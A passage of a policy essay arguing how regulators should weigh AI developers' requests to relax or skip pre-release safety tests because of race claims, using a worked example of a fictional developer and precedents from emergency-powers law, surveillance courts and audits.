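Judging each premise separately can also mislead officials. If the five premises are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. If each has a 51% chance, the combined chance is about 3%, even though each premise is more likely than not to be true. The combined chance would be higher if the premises tended to be true together, but officials should still judge the whole case as well as its parts.

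How strong the whole case must be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Under the earlier formula for acting on an emergency claim, a claim with a 33% chance of being right is enough only if wrongly relaxing the requirement would do less than about half the harm of wrongly keeping it. Reversibility affects both harms. Giving a model to a few vetted hospitals and logging their use might require only reasonable grounds, as in the medical rule. A public launch on the developer's own servers should require stronger evidence, because the developer can shut the model down but cannot recall dangerous information it has already released. Open-weight release should require clear and convincing evidence because it is irreversible.

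### Secret and self-interested evidence

Evidence about a foreign rival will often be classified. Refusing to consider any of it would make some real threats impossible to prove, but accepting an official's summary unchecked would let the government obtain an exemption by citing a file that nobody else can read. Someone with a security clearance and no stake in the request should read the underlying reports, including any that contradict the summary. During the missile gap controversy, a summary of the Air Force's view alone would have badly misled its readers.

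In some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate challenges secret evidence on behalf of someone who is not allowed to see it. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that suspects under severe restrictions must still learn enough of the case against them to answer it. An AI developer or a critic of a proposed exemption could likewise receive the essential claim, such as "a foreign developer will probably release a comparable model within six weeks", without learning its source. The government should also state how confident its analysts are and what would change their minds.

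Trade secrets are easier to handle. Drug makers give the FDA confidential manufacturing data, and the agency keeps it secret while publishing much of its reasoning. An AI regulator could similarly collect two developers' release dates without showing either company the other's. This would also avoid the antitrust problems that might arise if the companies exchanged schedules themselves.

Most people who understand a frontier model have an interest in its success. Their claims are still evidence, but how much they are worth depends on how often they would say the same thing if it were false. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a rival is as close as a developer claims. If the developer would make the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, hearing it should raise their estimate only to about 33%. If an independent evaluator would report a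 close rival 90% of the time when there is one and only 10% of the time when there is not, such a report should raise the estimate from 30% to about 79%.

An admission that harms the speaker is more persuasive than a claim that helps them. OpenAI had little commercial reason to classify Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity, so that finding deserves more weight than a claim by the company that a model is harmless. Documents written at the time of the events are also better evidence than statements written for the exemption request. For example, a schedule from January showing that Halden planned to launch in April would undermine a claim that testing had ruined a March launch.

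### A request to skip a thirty-day test

Suppose a law requires a government laboratory to test every frontier model for 30 days before release. Halden's model is ready on 1 March. Halden asks to skip the test because a rival will launch a comparable model on 15 March.

Halden already has 14 days before the rival's launch. If it takes the full test, it will launch on 31 March, so the dispute is over a 16-day lag. Assume a 10% chance that the model has a serious dangerous capability, that a 14-day test would find it 80% of the time and a 30-day test 95% of the time, and that Halden would fix whatever the laboratory found.

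| Length of test | Halden's launch | Chance of releasing an undetected danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days before the rival | 10% |
| 14 days | Same day as the rival | 2% |
| 30 days | 16 days after the rival | 0.5% |

The first 14 days of the 30-day test reduce the risk by eight percentage points without putting Halden behind its rival. The remaining 16 days reduce it by only 1.5 points, and the rival would launch first. The rival's launch date might therefore justify shortening the test to 14 days, but it cannot justify skipping the test.

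The agency should refuse to shorten the test if it finds that the rival, which confirms its launch date in confidence, has already taken the same 30-day test. Halden would then be late because it finished its model later. Suppose also that Halden can document no harm except lost sales, and that its researchers will carry on with the next model during the test. Halden would have shown that a rival is close, but not that coming second would do grave harm or that the test would change who leads in research. The case for refusal would be even stronger if Halden had only a rumour about the rival, or if a preliminary test had shown warning signs.

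The agency could reasonably shorten the test if the facts were different. Suppose the rival is abroad, where the law doesn't apply to it, and independent evaluators have found its safeguards much weaker. Several hospital groups must sign three-year contracts by 20 March, and their records show that they will choose the rival's model if Halden's is unavailable. Patients would then bear part of the harm. The laboratory could add staff, run the most important tests in 14 days and finish the rest while only those hospitals had access. Halden would have to withdraw the model if the later tests found a serious danger. But if the hospitals could easily postpone their contracts, premise 5 would fail and the full test should go ahead.

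A full waiver would need a reason other than the rival's launch. Halden might show, for example, that the model differs from one that passed last month only by a single correction to how it handles dates. If the laboratory confirmed that nothing relevant to the model's dangerous capabilities had changed, a new test would add almost no protection. An ongoing attack could also justify a waiver, but only for a release to defenders.

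### Deep uncertainty and the existing rules

Supporters of racing can object that nobody could meet such a test. Under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree even on rough probabilities, no one can prove that losing an AI race would be disastrous before it happens. Requiring proof would then in effect mean never relaxing safety requirements.

The objection would succeed against a demand for certainty, but the FDA's experience shows that an agency can act on incomplete evidence and reverse itself within months. A requester can also give a range. Suppose relaxing a rule would cut the rival's chance of winning by 0.5 to 2 percentage points but raise the risk of catastrophe by 2.5 to 5 points. If the two harms are equally bad, the agency should refuse, because even the smallest increase in catastrophe risk exceeds the largest benefit. Requesters can also make testable predictions. If Halden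 predicts the rival's launch date and test scores, and the rival misses both, the agency has reason to trust Halden's next forecast less.

When the ranges overlap, officials can often choose the mistake that is easier to reverse. But supporters of an exemption can reply that losing a race might be irreversible too. If a few weeks could decide who dominates the world, both sides could cite possible irreversible harm, so that alone would not settle who should bear the burden. The decision would then depend heavily on how much research the test delayed, which developers can measure.

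Another objection is that strict proof favours whoever benefits from the existing rule. A large developer that has already passed the tests can afford lawyers and evaluators, while a newcomer may have neither. Mack and Volvo stood to gain from the pollution limit they defended against Navistar. The people who would have benefited from a delayed product are less likely to appear at a hearing, because many of them do not know it would have helped them.

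Demands for evidence slowed virus testing early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when speed was vital. In February 2020, American laboratories needed an emergency authorisation before they could use their own tests, while many of the government's test kits did not work properly. For AI, the remedy is to make evidence cheaper to produce and to examine the safety rule as well as the request for an exemption. A regulator could pay for evaluations of small developers' models and publish how long its own tests take and what dangers they find. If a test has found nothing in five years, a developer should need less evidence to have it shortened, unless the test guards against a rare catastrophe.

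The FDA's response to the shortage also shows why some evidence should remain compulsory. On 29 February it let qualified laboratories start using virus tests it had not yet reviewed, provided they had validated the tests themselves and applied for authorisation within 15 working days. In March it let companies sell antibody tests, which detect past infection, without submitting their data for authorisation. Many of those tests proved unreliable, and in May the agency began requiring the companies to submit their data.

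## Procedures that stop exemptions without evidence

A strict evidence standard achieves little if the official who applies it can ignore it, as the coal-plant exemptions of 2025 suggest. Procedures determine who examines the evidence and what happens if nobody does. Governments have tried many safeguards on emergency powers and other exceptions, and the record of those safeguards is a rough guide to what would work for AI.

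### Who decides and what they must publish

People who rule on their own requests will usually approve them, so the first safeguard is to have someone else decide. In a crisis, the Senate of the Roman Republic could ask the two consuls, Rome's chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator with emergency powers for up to six months. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had little reason to exaggerate the danger. Rome appointed about 90 dictators in 300 years, and none stayed past the limit. Sulla and Caesar later revived the office without the six-month limit, but they had the support of armies.

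OpenAI and Anthropic mostly lack this separation, since the chief executive who usually helps approve a risky release is also responsible for revenue.

Requiring written reasons stops officials from inventing a justification later and gives courts something to test. Judge Lin could reject the Pentagon's claim about Anthropic because a four-page memorandum set it out. But this requirement is weak if it does not apply to renewals. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, recounts that Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025 because of insufficient energy production, then extended it a year later without further explanation. In the meantime, his administration had tried to block new wind farms. A duty to answer the strongest contrary evidence would have forced him to explain why.

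A public register prevents exemptions from being hidden or forgotten. In the early 1970s a Senate committee set out to study one national emergency, which President Truman had declared in 1950, and found that four were still in force, including one over a postal strike, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). Even now, nobody appears to have ended or renewed the swine flu emergency of 2009, according to *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list maintained by the Brennan Center for Justice, a New York legal institute.

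Secrets can go in a confidential annex, as long as someone independent reads it. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in its public Risk Reports. When the company uses an outside reviewer, the reviewer sees an almost complete version and comments publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable. An exemption register could work the same way.

### Limits on what an exemption allows

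Keeping exemptions narrow prevents people from using a real problem to justify unrelated measures. The Biden administration used the COVID-19 emergency to justify cancelling more than $400 billion in student loans, but the Supreme Court ruled that it had exceeded its authority. American law makes such overreach easier because, according to Diamond, nearly 100 statutory powers have no meaningful condition other than a declared emergency. An AI exemption should name the model, the requirement it relaxes, the permitted users and the dates.

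Substitute safeguards preserve some protection while the original requirement is suspended. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, can allow a risky deal if the buyer accepts conditions, which by law must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In 2024 the committee announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaking such an agreement in 2020 and 2021. Monitoring has to be much faster than that when the danger is a released AI model.

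In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former committee staffer applies the same test to the White House accord of September 2026. The accord fails it because the companies say only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt controls and audits. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards.

### The National Emergencies Act

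A sunset clause keeps an exemption from outlasting its justification only if renewing the exemption takes some effort. Under the National Emergencies Act, presidents routinely renew emergencies each year by publishing a notice and informing Congress. There were 48 emergencies in force in 2025, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, up from 34 in 2019, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Keeping an Eye on "National Emergencies"*. The oldest dates from November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, which ended in January 1981.

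The first 65 declarations on the Brennan Center for Justice's list run from 1979 to May 2020. In June 2026, 31 of them were in force, and more than half of those were over 16 years old.

Congress originally planned to end emergencies by majority votes in both chambers, without the president's consent. The Supreme Court ruled this kind of legislative veto unconstitutional in 1983. Congress must now pass a resolution that the president can veto, so a president and 34 senators can keep an emergency going. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 such resolutions, and only one had become law, according to the Congressional Research Service. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it.

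Congress voted twice to end Trump's 2019 border emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*. In 2025 the Senate voted twice to end the emergency behind his tariffs on Canada, but the House had blocked such measures, according to Sen. Kaine's office's *Senate votes to block tariffs on Canada*. The House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canada emergency in February 2026, The Washington Times (2026) reported. That was 68 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs nine days later.

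The act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to "consider a vote" on each emergency. The Congressional Research Service found that a Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980. It found no public record of another such meeting until a member introduced a resolution in the Congress of 2005–2006.

This record is somewhat less alarming than it looks, because all but three of the emergencies in force in 2019 involved the law that presidents use for economic sanctions, and many members of Congress may be content to leave sanctions on North Korea in place. Those members could pass an ordinary sanctions law instead, but the act lets them avoid deciding because an emergency continues if they do nothing.

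Several reformers want to reverse that default. A witness from the Brennan Center for Justice told Congress that an emergency should end after 30 days unless Congress approves it. A House committee unanimously approved a bill to do this in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. An AI exemption should likewise lapse if whoever decides on it does nothing.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

In 2004 Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed an "emergency constitution" that would make each renewal of emergency powers harder than the last. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001 about the power to detain terrorism suspects without the usual evidence. He argued that a terrorist attack can kill huge numbers of people but will not replace the government as an invasion might, so the long-term danger is that the government will keep the powers it took while people were frightened.

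In his scheme, the executive could act alone for a week, or two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. In a chamber of 100, an emergency that began on 1 March could continue with 51 votes in the spring but would need 80 by September or October.

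Ackerman admits that these rising thresholds would give the government more reason to hide its mistakes. He would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and give those committees immediate access to every document. After the emergency, an opposition-led inquiry would have a year to publish a report. He also expects the thresholds to make the government act more mildly from the start, since it would soon need its opponents' votes.

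South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which extensions after the first few months need a 60% vote. When Ackerman wrote, the governing party held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5%, so it could have met a 60% threshold alone but not a 70% one. A larger weakness is that the government can avoid the vote entirely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month without parliament's approval, and it lasted about two years. Strict renewal rules are of little use if officials can choose a less strict procedure, as American agencies can when they reclassify an AI system as not high-impact.

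Some constitutional lawyers reject a separate regime for emergencies. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, criticise talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of peril. This objection is weaker against AI exemptions, because a testing rule is not a constitutional right and legislators already write exceptions into such rules.

A more practical objection is that a stubborn minority could end a state of emergency while the danger is still real. Ackerman answers that if devastating attacks continued, 80% of legislators would still support the state of emergency. That may be too optimistic in a polarised country.

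The same trade-off applies to a small panel. Suppose each of three members independently approves a justified renewal 80% of the time and an unjustified one 30% of the time. A majority vote would approve about 90% of justified renewals and 22% of unjustified ones. Requiring unanimity would reduce approvals of unjustified renewals to about 3%, but approvals of justified ones would also fall, to 51%. Unanimity is therefore sensible for renewals, when there has been time to use a safer measure, but too strict for a first decision in a crisis.

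Rising vote thresholds also measure agreement rather than evidence, and a frightened legislature might reach 80% because of bad intelligence. They still suit the race claim well, because a race has no natural end. Supporters of the claim would have to persuade more people each time instead of relying on the original vote.

### Technical reviewers and courts

Independent technical review catches false or weak evidence that a judge or minister would miss. How well it works depends partly on who pays. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories had been hiring and paying their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the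 pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the change in payment alone mattered. Measuring pollution is also easier than judging what an AI model might do.

Court review lets someone outside the executive strike down an unlawful exemption. American judges often refuse to decide whether a national emergency exists, but they sometimes examine the facts closely. Diamond cites a judge who blocked Trump from using the National Guard in Oregon because his reasons were "simply untethered to facts", and five courts that stopped the administration from halting offshore wind projects. Diamond wants courts to hold hearings and demand more documents when an administration repeatedly claims doubtful emergencies.

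However, courts need a legal standard to apply. One waiver in the Defense Production Act requires only that the president has declared a national emergency, which leaves a judge almost nothing to check. Courts can also be slow. Judge Lin issued her final ruling six months after Hegseth announced his penalties against Anthropic, although she had blocked some of them earlier.

### The surveillance court

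A court may need to work in secret if the evidence is classified. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, decides whether the government may wiretap suspected spies and terrorists. The government normally presents its case alone, because a target who knew about the request could avoid the surveillance.

From 1979 to 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications, or about 0.03%. Critics called the court a rubber stamp, but this rate covers only final applications. The government usually sends the court's lawyers a draft first, and if they or the judge raise doubts, the government can revise or withdraw the application without a recorded refusal. In 2013 the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that over three months the court's questions had led to substantial changes in 24.4% of the matters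 it handled.

Later statistics include more of these changes. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications, granted 1,147 as requested, modified 391, and refused 50 in part and 26 entirely, so it changed or refused about 29%. That rate still doesn't show whether its decisions were right, because even a court that approves everything may be careless or may be so strict that officials bring only strong cases.

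In 2015 Congress told the court to appoint outside advocates in cases that raised new or significant legal questions, unless it judged this inappropriate. Their most useful intervention came in 2018, when they challenged the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans. The court found the rules inadequate, an appeals court largely agreed, and the FBI had to start writing down its reasons before reading the results of such searches. The advocates have much less effect on routine applications, because judges rarely appoint them for those.

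Four such applications targeted Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, and a different judge approved each one. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. The FBI had left out information that weakened the case against Page, so the judges could not weigh it. An advocate with access to the FBI's files might have found it. Secret hearings on AI exemptions should therefore always include someone whose job is to argue against the request.

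### Staff reports and later audits

Staff who are protected when they report problems can reveal what an applicant has left out. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them. California's SB 53 now protects employees who work on catastrophic risks and requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

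Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. One recipient must be an executive who does not work under the officer responsible for the policy, and complaints about that officer can go to a board member. The board gets an update every quarter. These are sensible rules, but the public cannot see how many reports staff have made or what happened to them.

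Auditing exemptions after they are granted catches mistakes that earlier checks missed and makes the next applicant more careful. After the Page case, the inspector general examined 29 other surveillance applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements. The Justice Department later judged that only two of the errors mattered. Even so, auditing the Page case alone would not have shown how common careless paperwork was, so auditors should also audit some exemptions chosen at random.

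Anthropic commissions an outside audit of its policy about once a year, but the audit covers only whether the company followed its procedures. An auditor could find that the right people approved a Risk Report on time without assessing whether they should have approved it.

### Who could check AI exemptions in December 2026

Several organisations could help examine an exemption request, but most depend on the developer's cooperation.

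| Checker | Powers | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Tests models under voluntary agreements | Part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry |
| UK AISI | Tests models that developers agree to share | Needs to stay on good terms with American companies and their government |
| European Commission | Can demand access to general-purpose models and fine their providers | Also wants to make European companies more competitive |
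| Auditors under Illinois law | None until January 2028; yearly audits after that | The audited company hires them |
| Evaluators embedded in companies | See internal systems, with no legal power to stop a release | The company controls their access |
| Company boards | Can overrule the chief executive | Responsible for the company's commercial success |

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers, which took effect in August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American body has a general power both to test an unreleased frontier model and to stop its release.

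A board with the formal power to block a release may hesitate to use it if the staff and investors want the release. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board.

Embedded evaluators know more than outsiders but have less freedom. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest, though it still needs their permission to see unreleased models. Anthropic's rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports are stricter than the usual ban on owning shares. Reviewers may not have close personal ties to anyone at the company, and their organisation's income must not depend entirely on developers like Anthropic. Anthropic's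 Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

Those reviewers have 30 days to comment, which is too slow for an urgent exemption. A regulator would need evaluators on call, already cleared to see secrets and familiar with the main models. It could assign them itself and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. Frontier developers could finance the fund through a fee based on their revenue.

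### The thirty-day test, day by day

The table shows how a regulator could handle Halden's request to skip the 30-day test, discussed above, in the version in which a foreign rival will launch on 15 March and several hospital groups must sign contracts by 20 March. In this example, the evidence supports a shorter first round of tests, followed by a release to those hospitals only.

| Date | Who acts | What happens |
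|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Halden and the laboratory | Halden files its request. The laboratory starts the full test at once, with the most important checks first. |
| 2 March | Duty officer at the regulator | Publishes a provisional decision with reasons and puts the rival's plans in a confidential annex. Halden may not release anything yet. |
| 3–6 March | Opposing advocate, outside evaluator, Halden's staff | The advocate argues against the request, the evaluator checks the testing plan, and staff can report concerns in confidence. |
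| 7 March | Three-member panel | Confirms, narrows or cancels the decision by majority vote. If it does not vote, the request fails. |
| 8–14 March | A court | Hears any appeal and can suspend the planned release. |
| 14 March | The laboratory | Reports the first results to the panel. |
| 15 March | Halden | If the panel finds no serious danger in the results, gives the named hospitals access and logs their use. |
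| 30 March | The laboratory | Finishes the remaining tests. |
| 31 March | The regulator | The exemption expires. Halden can launch publicly if the model has passed. |
| By 30 June | An auditor | Reports whether Halden kept to the conditions and whether the rival launched as predicted. |

The laboratory has to start work before the panel rules on the request. If it waited for the decision on 7 March, the first 14 days of testing would end on 20 March, and the hospitals would get the model on 21 March, a day after their deadline to sign.

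If the laboratory needed another week at the end of March, the hospitals would still lose access on the 31st unless all three panel members agreed to an extension. The panel could grant only one, so Halden would have to ask the legislature for a second. If the laboratory found a serious danger at any point, the duty officer could end the exemption that day without waiting for the panel.

### Objections

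A real emergency might be over before a panel met, so an official could grant temporary permission for the panel to review afterwards. Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can approve urgent wiretapping at once but must apply to the court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance has to stop, and the government generally cannot use what it collected as evidence. Similarly, during an attack, a duty officer could let Halden give its model to defenders within an hour, with the permission lapsing after three days unless the panel confirmed it. The officer should not be able to approve an open-weight release alone, because a later refusal could not undo it.

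Reviewers can also start approving requests without proper scrutiny, particularly if they see the same applicants every month and hear only one side. A regulator should publish how many requests it grants, changes and refuses, and how many applicants withdraw. It could test its reviewers with invented requests that contain hidden faults. In 2015 undercover testers got mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure that counting confiscated items would not have revealed.

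A formal route may also make exemptions seem normal. Ackerman concedes that officials who have emergency procedures will be tempted to use them for moderate crises. American presidents declared about seven national emergencies per four-year term from 1981 to January 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review, and Trump declared that many in the first month of his second term.

The law professors Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet have suggested instead that officials who must break the law in a crisis should admit it openly and ask the public to forgive them afterwards. Ackerman fears that officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue will keep doing it. Their proposal would work even less well against a large AI company, which might treat Illinois's maximum first penalty of $1 million as a cost of doing business. A better remedy is to treat repeated exemptions as evidence against the rule. A regulator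 that grants the same kind of exemption three times in a year should have to either propose a permanent change to the rule, with public comment, or stop granting the exemption.

Supporters of racing can object that foreign rivals face no such checks. In the Halden example, though, the checks take place while the laboratory is testing, so they do not delay Halden. If the panel had refused the exemption, Halden would have lost 16 days to the test itself, and the evidence would not have justified a shorter one. The objection is stronger if a rival is secretly about to automate AI research, since even a few days might then matter. That is a reason to keep panel members with security clearances on call through the night. The claim that a rival is so close also most needs an opposing advocate, because it would rest on the same kind of intelligence that once overestimated the number of Soviet missiles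 by hundreds.
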